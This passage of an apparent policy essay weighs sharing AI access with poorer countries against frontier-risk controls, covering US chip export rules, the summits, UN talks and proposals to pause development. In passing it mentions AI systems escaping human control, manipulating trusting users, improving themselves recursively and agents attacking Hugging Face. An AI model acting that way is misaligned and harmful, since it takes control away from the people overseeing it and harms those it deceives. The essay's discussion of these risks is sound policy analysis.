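**Technology transfer and capacity-building.** Countries could share computing power, as European countries share the CERN physics laboratory. Companies could also charge less in poor countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) reports further ideas from a workshop. One is to offer datasets and small multilingual models as public infrastructure, as India did with its digital payment system. Another is to pool patents, which has widened access to medicines.

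**Non-proliferation.** Under what Dennis and colleagues call a "Grand Bargain", countries that joined safety efforts would get access to AI's benefits and would keep high-risk models from non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, in which the most advanced chips play roughly the role of enriched uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter. Only members could own chips that might lead to superintelligence, and they would have to accept international supervision.

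Technology transfer and non-proliferation can conflict. The workshop wanted countries at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi to commit to open-weight models, but nobody can attach lasting conditions to a model that anyone can download. For frontier systems, Dennis and colleagues suggest "structured access", in which people use a model through the developer's servers and the developer can limit what they do. In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) likewise want wider access to come with safety assurances.

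What countries share also affects whether others race to build frontier AI. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, taking part costs 20 and a lagging country has a 10% chance of winning. It would lose 10 on average by racing, so it stays out. If its rivals share technology that raises its chance to 30%, it would gain 10 on average, so it joins. A payment of 15 for staying out would exceed that gain, so it would stay out again. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a related distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power.

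### What could go wrong with the bargain

Most countries have little frontier AI development to give up in exchange for access. Malawi could promise not to build superintelligence, but the promise would be worth almost nothing to the United States. The countries already building frontier AI are the ones whose restraint would matter most, and they need access least. By contrast, dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons with enough time and money, so it was worth offering them something in return for a promise not to. Poorer countries have other things to offer, such as minerals, large markets and help in stopping chip smuggling, but a deal over these might do little to make AI safer.

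Both sides would also have reason to doubt each other's promises. No court can force a rich country to keep paying, and after decades of missed aid targets, poorer countries would be right to ask for guarantees. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes escalating penalties for countries that break the rules. A violator would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, and could later lose the certification it needs to connect to other members' AI infrastructure. The paper concedes that such agreements are hard to enforce between hostile governments, and that AI moves faster than diplomacy.

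Another danger is that access becomes a means of pressure. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then demand concessions from another country for access it could previously have bought freely. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out that earlier schemes for sharing the gains from genetic resources and outer space rarely changed the balance of power. They think India might get better terms because it is a large market for American AI companies.

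National security may prevent the most valuable exchanges, because governments will be least willing to share AI when it matters most militarily. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. Without one, a country that dislikes one side's conditions can ask the other for a better offer.

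### American rules on AI chips

The United States has already used its control over advanced chips to attach conditions to AI access. It restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration, in its last days, extended the controls worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies access to chips and models if they accepted safety and security measures.

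The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy practically none. Most other countries could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, not counting purchases under separate allowances for small orders and approved companies. A government could double that limit by aligning its technology security and export controls with American policy. The rule therefore offered access in exchange for restraint, on terms the United States set alone.

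In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that officials called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to Kharon, they also complained that it downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

The administration then made individual deals. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to American technology. G42 did accept restraint in exchange for access, but the restraint concerned China's influence rather than the safety of the AI that G42 would build.

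A rule in the Federal Register (2026) eased the restrictions on China itself in January 2026. Officials would now consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips and that China would receive no more than half as many of each product as those customers did. Buyers needed security procedures, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Apart from the usual limits on military use, these conditions protected America's lead and did not address how safely a Chinese company developed AI.

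Companies could still get around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold in a technical unit, equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights.

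The November rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the US commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips moving on from these countries. American companies can qualify for an exemption, so an American cloud company in São Paulo may not need a licence where a Brazilian competitor does. The rule took effect without the usual comment period beforehand.

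In less than two years, the United States announced a global system, abandoned it, relaxed sales to China and imposed new requirements on five countries it had not accused of breaking any agreement. Governments can change their policies for good reasons, and smuggling is a real problem. But a country that gives up its own chip or AI industry in return for American supplies needs those supplies for decades, and this record gives it little reason to expect them for that long.

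### Can a supplier take access back?

A supplier can enforce a bargain only with benefits it is still able to withhold, and these depend on what it has shared:

| What a country receives | What the supplier can withdraw | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | All further use | Past answers and what people learned from them |
| Rented computing power | All further use | Models it has already trained and copied |
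| Chips | Repairs, software updates and newer chips | The chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Model weights | Later versions | The model and every copy |
| Training for engineers | Further training | The engineers' knowledge |
| Money | Later payments | Whatever it has bought |

Suppose that a country would gain G by breaking the rules, that others would catch it with probability q, and that it would then lose future access worth V. If it considers only its own interest, it keeps the bargain when

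q × V > G

If a country has a 50% chance of getting caught cheating and would then lose future access worth $10 billion, its expected loss is $5 billion, which is enough to deter it from cheating for a gain of $3 billion. If another supplier would replace 60% of the lost access, the country stands to lose only $4 billion, so its expected loss falls to $2 billion and it cheats. If it already has the weights of a model that does everything it needs, future access is worth almost nothing to it, so a supplier that gives a country everything first has little left to bargain with.

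The nuclear record is similar. After India's 1974 test, Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept its Canadian-supplied reactor running until 2010. The United States stopped supplying fuel to two power reactors it had built at Tarapur, and France took over. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at American urging, exempted India from their rules, although it still had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT.

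The new chip rule relies on future supplies in the same way. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials can't easily repossess chips in Malaysia, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so losing access to the next generation is a serious threat.

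Engineers could make chips easier to control by building in ways to limit their use remotely. Dennis and colleagues say this needs much more research, and buyers may refuse such chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips it sold to China. The company denied there were any.

The easier it is for a supplier to withdraw access, the more the recipient depends on that supplier. Customers around the world lost access to Anthropic's newest models after the American order of June 2026, though they had broken no agreement. If a supplier can cut off access at any moment to enforce a safety condition, it can also cut off a hospital during a trade dispute.

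Nuclear diplomats have a partial remedy for this. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, a small version of the bank Eisenhower proposed. A country that accepts inspections can buy from the reserve if it loses its fuel supply for political reasons, so it has less need to make its own fuel. A shared pool of computing power could do the same for AI if no single government could close it. The pool would also need a good model to run, and a developer would have to deposit one under rules that prevented the developer or its government from withdrawing it at will.

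## Should talks on frontier risks wait until access is shared?

Between 2023 and 2026, the main subject of the large international AI meetings moved from the dangers of the most capable systems to who gets to use AI. Hardly any government has asked for talks on frontier risk to stop, but diplomats can postpone them without anyone proposing a delay, by filling the agenda with other subjects.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

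The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, signed a declaration. Bengio and colleagues quote its central point, that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The signatories were concerned about misuse, loss of control and attacks on computer systems. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, so the first declaration addressed both frontier risks and access.

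At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes a summit that celebrated large investments and presented regulation as a possible barrier to progress. The United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement. Two months later, at an African summit in Kigali, governments adopted a declaration that stressed AI's potential for development more than its risks.

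The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

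The endorsers committed themselves to very little. They recognised that countries need affordable connections and AI resources. To that end, they "take note of" a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a platform for copying successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook for training workers. In diplomatic language, this means acknowledging that something exists without endorsing it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration contains no sums of money, deadlines or targets, so a country could endorse it and then do nothing without breaking a promise.

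The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the summit's main text. The closest passage, on secure and trustworthy AI, recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools. Dropping frontier risk from the text did little for access. India's government still saw safety as its concern. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security critical priorities and wrote that AI safety was closely tied to inclusion for the Global South.

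### Both subjects at the United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue where every government could discuss it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July 2026. Its members serve in a personal capacity and do not recommend particular policies.

The panel distinguishes access to AI from influence over it. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain the use of AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. The panel also finds that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse because poorer countries have less capacity to limit the damage. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training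 data. This evidence makes it hard to treat unequal access and dangerous AI as separate subjects.

The report also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, a two-year postponement would span three and a half to six doublings, and negotiators would return to systems that could complete tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long.

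The panel cites a probably outdated UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not engaged in major discussions on governing AI. The estimate seems to come from a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which counted the countries that had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Many more countries have taken part in such discussions since then.

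In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." He concluded from the panel's work that governments and the public will keep losing influence over where AI leads as long as it develops without common rules.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The main sessions were on AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

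Safety had its own session, but neither loss of control nor the misuse of frontier models was among the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists those areas as AI's promise and wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

### China's offer to developing countries

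China had emphasised equality before the summits did. In the English text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries. The ministry later wrote that all countries, whatever their size, strength or wealth, "have the right to AI development". This right is broader than the one Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend, because it includes taking part in developing and governing AI as well as benefiting from it.

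In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, China's President Xi (2026) said he wanted to help the Global South build capacity to prevent a new "historical injustice". He also said that AI must always remain under human control and called for better measures against losing that control, but he did not ask for either goal to be put off until the other was met.

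His offers to developing countries were modest. They included AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and 5,000 training places over five years. The training places average fewer than eight a year for each of the roughly 130 countries in the Global South.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is unsure whether he means the same thing by it as safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group adds that Chinese officials gave the safety of large models low priority while China's models lagged, and higher priority as they approached the frontier. If she is right, China lends some support to the view that access should come first, since its government took frontier risk more seriously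 once its own companies had the technology. But China had gained the ability to build frontier models, and giving more Chinese people chatbots would be unlikely to have had the same effect.

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and remarked on how few African countries had joined. The remark about African countries seems wrong, because The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten among the founders.

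### Is frontier risk a rich-country concern?

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes the clearest case for putting access first on the agenda. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, holds that for the Global South, AI is "first and foremost a development issue". Its priorities for the Dialogue included control over national data, a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer and open-source AI. The statement did not mention loss of control or biological weapons. A government whose clinics lack electricity has good reason to use its short speaking time on development priorities like these.

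That position is milder than saying frontier risk concerns only rich countries. The South Centre also wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and tests. The Global Digital Justice Forum (2026), which Third World Network describes as a network of civil society groups from developing countries, chose safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of its priorities for the Dialogue and cited growing evidence of harm.

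Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that frontier development threatens poorer countries in particular. By highly capable AI they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

1. Companies could automate the call-centre, computing and factory work that they now send abroad because labour is cheap there, so poorer countries would lose export income.
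2. Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted attacks could make wars more frequent and more deadly. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone, and foreign governments stand accused of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan.
3. Governments could set AI agents to watch and threaten dissidents indefinitely, in countries where courts and privacy laws offer little protection.
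4. AI could manipulate people who trust it. In one international survey, people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did.
5. Models that developers train mainly on Western data and human feedback could spread Western values at the expense of other cultures.
6. Developers could lose control of a system whose goals conflict with human welfare, and it could kill people on a huge scale.

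People can suffer any of these harms without having had access to frontier AI. Wider access could make some of them worse, since militias could use it too. But only the second and sixth dangers overlap much with the frontier risks that governments listed at Bletchley. An agreement that prevented every engineered pandemic and runaway system could still leave Kenya without its call centres. The list therefore supports joining the talks and widening them more than it supports accepting the Bletchley agenda as it stood.

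The evidence is weakest for the danger of manipulation. A survey shows how much people say they trust AI, which may differ from how easily it deceives them. Abungu and colleagues also point to lower levels of schooling, but most of that evidence concerns belief in misinformation rather than conversations with a persuasive AI.

Abungu and colleagues argue that once highly capable AI exists, a single poor country can do little about it, because people can get around website blocks and the data centres may be abroad. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western countries while development is still under way. They do not show that the companies would listen. A coalition that includes India, with its huge market, would have a better chance than one of small countries.

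### Does safety have to come before development?

Wiaterek and Perlo treat safety and security as prerequisites for development, which reverses the access-first order. They are answering the view that governments with little money and many urgent problems must choose between encouraging AI and regulating it, and that rules would delay the benefits.

Part of their answer is that failures are expensive. Wiaterek and colleagues report that a ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies in 2022 cost the country about 2.4% of its yearly GDP. A government that puts its tax and health systems online without protecting them could easily lose more than it gained. They also say cybercrime cost Africa $4.12 billion in 2021, or 10% of GDP, but that can't be right. Africa's combined GDP was about $2.7 trillion that year, which would make the share about 0.15%.

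They also argue that people adopt technologies they trust, and credit M-Pesa's success partly to its security and institutional backing. This is a good reason to build secure products but a weaker one to put rules first, since M-Pesa ran for four years before Kenya's parliament passed a law on payment systems. Wiaterek and colleagues add that public trust in AI is already high in the Global Majority. If so, distrust probably isn't what holds back adoption there. Abungu and colleagues count the same trust as a weakness.

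Another of their examples is the Bataan nuclear power station in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They blame a failure to consider local risks. The plant stood near a dormant volcano, and the government abandoned it in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. But that government had just taken power in a revolution, and there were allegations of bribery over the contract, so safety was only part of the reason.

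These cases suggest that safety often helps development, but not that it is a strict precondition. Costa Rica, for example, did not have to stop every hacker before it could grow richer. The cases are also mostly about safety within a country, and protecting a hospital's records does not affect how a laboratory in California tests its next model.

Wiaterek and Perlo want regional bodies, such as the African AI Council, to pool experts and speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks. They also recommend research on neglected questions, such as how safe models are in local languages and how AI affects informal workers. A government could follow that advice and have something to contribute at talks on frontier risks.

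### Does one subject crowd out the other?

Groups consulted before the Geneva meeting had different top priorities, but these did not necessarily conflict. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. But respondents could choose up to four priorities, so those who favoured one subject may also have wanted the other. The programme gave both subjects a main session.

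The summits are better evidence of displacement, because safety dominated the first one and had disappeared from the declaration by the fourth. But the timing does not suggest that poorer countries' demands for access pushed it out. The change came in Paris, a year before the first summit in the Global South, and the rival subject there was investment. Governments that want few rules on AI also have their own reasons to avoid talking about risk. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, and Tanner and colleagues report that its representative in Geneva emphasised adoption and economic growth.

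Governments have limited staff to send to talks. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, diplomats could have attended a G7 summit in France, an American-led summit on supply chains in Washington, three overlapping UN events in Geneva (including the Dialogue), and a conference in Shanghai. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that even most rich governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot cover every meeting, but separate talks on access and safety would only add more.

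Talks would cost governments much less than safety institutes, so money is less of a constraint on them. If a hundred poorer countries each spent $1 million a year on negotiators and advisers, the total would be $100 million a year, or about 3% of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for a Global Fund on AI. Britain started its safety institute with £100 million, and a poor country that did the same would have to spend less on something else. Several countries could share one institute instead.

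Only a comparison of governments' budgets before and after they joined talks on frontier risks could show whether the talks took money away from sharing access. The New Delhi Declaration provides no money for frontier risks or for access, so leaving frontier risks out of it did not free any money for access.

### Who needs a say in the rules?

Guterres holds that talks on access and danger can proceed together if every country takes part. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) also favour a UN-centred system that covers both safety and inclusion, and warn that countries' different priorities and levels of development already obstruct cooperation. The South Centre goes further and considers talks on governing AI legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice.

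A country can have an equal voice in frontier talks without having equal access to the technology. It can vote on rules for models it does not have, just as countries without nuclear weapons helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A lack of legitimacy is therefore a reason to change who takes part in the talks, but not to postpone them. Postponing the talks would leave decisions with those who make them now. The UN panel notes that private firms already make many of the decisions about safeguards, release timing and access.

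People probably also comply better with rules they helped to make. In an experiment that Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman published in 2010, students cooperated more under a rule when their group had voted for it than when a computer imposed the same rule. This result may not apply to governments, but India objected to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly because it had no role in writing it. But taking part is not always enough. India sat on the committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still refused to join because it considered the terms unequal.

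How much it matters if a country refuses to join depends on the rule. The United States and China could agree to limit the training of dangerous models without waiting for everyone else, because they have most of the computing power. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless those two countries cooperated on specific issues. But rules against hosting unlicensed data centres or distributing dangerous open models could fail if even a few countries stayed out. Countries that might host such activities should join the talks from the start, even if they have no frontier AI.

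Attending talks does not guarantee influence over them. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 13 hours, or most of a two-day meeting. The Global Network Initiative reported that participants at a related event concluded that international AI governance still gave the people it affects symbolic inclusion rather than real agency. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better model because developing countries can block any of its decisions.

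It is still reasonable to argue for delay, because a government without experts might accept rules it cannot assess, and early rules might lock in the advantages of the countries that wrote them. Negotiators could reduce both risks by paying for independent advisers and requiring a full review after a few years. Waiting for wider access would help much less, because using a chatbot does not teach an official how to test one for dangerous abilities. The UN panel suggests more direct ways to build that expertise, such as regional safety institutes and placing technical specialists with regulators.

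## Should frontier development wait until existing AI has spread?

Delaying diplomatic talks on frontier risk does not slow anyone's research. Delaying the research itself is a much bigger demand, but there is a better case for it.

### What waiting could achieve

If every developer stopped training more capable models today but kept making the existing ones cheaper, more reliable and easier to get, institutions would have more time to adapt. Clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi left many of their AI program's warnings unresolved until colleagues coached them, and a country's courts or schools would need far longer than a few clinics did. A ministry that spends two years writing rules for chatbots may publish them just as people switch to agents, but its rules would still fit if the models' capabilities had stayed the same.

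Existing models also have large unused benefits. By Microsoft's count, only about one in six working-age people in the Global South uses generative AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products. For example, today's models are probably good enough to support a tool that checks a nurse's notes in Hausa, but the tool also needs engineers, local data and a clinic willing to test it.

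Halting frontier development would make smaller countries less dependent on foreign AI companies. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If the leading developers stopped and the others caught up, any government with enough chips could soon run a model about as good as the best in the world, and no foreign company could switch it off. Criminals could run it too, so the halt would have to come while the best models were still reasonably safe to share.

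Finally, waiting could let more people consent to far more capable AI, since most of those who would live with it have never used even today's AI. This argument is weaker than the others, because using a chatbot teaches a person little about living with a system that outperforms every scientist. A government can also ask for its citizens' consent through an election or a referendum before all of them have used a chatbot.

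### What advocates of a pause want

The best-known current advocates of a pause do not make worldwide access a condition for ending it. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against unchecked AI development. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wants to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

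His earlier proposal, in *Chapter 8* (2025) of a longer essay, was to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence, however much access people had to today's models. His institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The requirement for public support is the closest any of these proposals comes to the argument from consent.

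Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. The group wants to prevent the building of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Demonstrators in London, pictured in Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, wanted a pause until laws provide safety measures and democratic controls.

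In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for something milder than waiting until existing AI has spread. They requested American support for an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, so that there would be an option to buy time for security and oversight.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to slow down without stopping. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society needs time for public deliberation.

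All these people want a pause mainly to allow time for making AI safe and controllable. Existing AI would probably spread in the meantime, but the length of the pause would not depend on that.

### Does slow adoption already give societies time?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay on which the slides are based, argue that AI is more like electricity and the internet than a new species. They base this view on a distinction between three stages, which the law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Training a new language model is invention, building a research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest because firms have to change their habits, contracts and rules.

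Counting users can overstate how much people use AI. According to the essay, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If use stays this limited, a new model will change little when it is released, and societies will get much of the time to adapt that a pause would give them.

This weakens the case for a pause, but it also means a pause would do less harm. If hospitals will take ten years to absorb the models they already have, they would lose little from a two-year delay to the next one.

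The argument is stronger for benefits than for dangers. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them. Recursive self-improvement also requires only the laboratory itself to adopt AI. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation.

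Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position more than revised it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they warned new supporters that disappointment with one product, GPT-5, is a poor reason to accept the thesis. That November, they and several members of the AI Futures Project listed points on which both sides agreed, including that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether such AI is coming soon.

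### How long would the wait last?

A rule that frontier development must wait until everyone has AI needs a fixed target, because AI keeps improving. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by early December. If each version had to spread for ten years before work on the next could start, those three versions would have taken thirty years. Later versions would spread faster, since users of an online service get each new version at once, but people without a phone or electricity would still be waiting for the first. A complete halt would keep the target fixed, since nothing newer would appear.

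The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a treaty allowed more capable models once 80% of working-age people in the Global South used AI. The share is now about 16%. If it rises by 4 percentage points a year, the wait lasts

(80 − 16) / 4 = 16 years

and ends in 2042. The share has recently been rising by only about 3 points a year, which would make the wait 21 years.

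Technologies rarely spread in a straight line, though. Growth is usually slow at first, fastest when about half of the eventual users have the technology, and slow again when only the hardest people to reach remain. The standard equation for such an S-shaped curve is

yearly growth = r × s × (1 − s/K)

where

- s is the share of people who use the technology,
- K is the ceiling, the share who will ever use it,
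- r sets the speed.

With a ceiling of 100%, growth of 4 points a year at a share of 16% means that r = 0.04 / (0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 0.30. Growth then speeds up to about 7 points a year when half of people use AI, and the share reaches 80% after about ten years, in the second half of the 2030s. A lower ceiling lengthens the wait:

| Path of AI use in the South | Wait if growth starts at 3 points a year | Wait if growth starts at 4 points a year |
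|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 21 years | 16 years |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100% | 14 years | 10 years |
| S-curve, ceiling of 90% | 16 years | 12 years |
| S-curve, ceiling of 66% | Never ends | Never ends |

The last ceiling is roughly the share of people in the South who now use the internet. If that share stopped rising, AI use could not reach 80%, however good or cheap the models became. Halting frontier research would not connect anyone to the internet, so the treaty would also need money for power lines, phones and data. Even 16 years would be quick by historical standards, since the technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied took an average of 42 years just to reach a country.

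Far more capable AI may come much sooner than that. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023, before most of the recent progress, gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

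If the AI Futures Project is right, an 80% rule would make companies wait about a decade to build systems they could otherwise build within a year or two. If the older survey is right, the South would probably reach 80% before companies could build such systems, so the rule would do little to delay them. The rule would therefore have its largest effect when companies and governments had the most to gain by breaking it.

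### Lives, rivals and prices

People die while they wait for better technology, as Bostrom argued about life extension. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a ten-year halt would lead to a great many deaths. The forecast seems optimistic, because a new drug still needs years of trials, and Amodei runs a company that would lose a lot from a halt. But delaying even a much smaller medical benefit would do serious harm.

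Many people also die because medicine that already exists has not reached them. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, even though effective drugs, bed nets and vaccines exist. Faster delivery would save more of these children than faster research would. This is a reason to spend more on delivery, but governments could do that without stopping the research.

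Rival states pose a harder problem for any plan to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause but shares some of this concern. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

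Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best closed models had reached 93 days earlier. A ten-year wait is about forty times as long as that lag. If only American companies waited, Chinese companies would very likely take the lead. It might take them more than 93 days, because matching a rival's model is easier than surpassing it and China has much less computing power.

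An agreement that binds both countries does not look close. Aguirre's institute reports that at the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China calls the idea a "Cold War tactic". However, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

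A pause might also be hard to end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress now depends on a huge flow of investment, and that investors who left during a pause might not come back. This is speculative, since investors returned after earlier slumps in AI. But a government that planned to resume in 2037 could not be sure the laboratories would still exist.

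The last objection is that frontier research makes older AI cheaper, so stopping it could slow the spread of existing AI. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the fall varied considerably between tasks. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price.

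Open-weight models have also stayed close to the frontier as it moved. Raschka's examples were between 64 and 175 days behind when they came out. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the lag it measured in October 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a wider gap for hacking, at six to seven months. These figures compare publicly available models, so open models are further behind any models the leading companies have not released.

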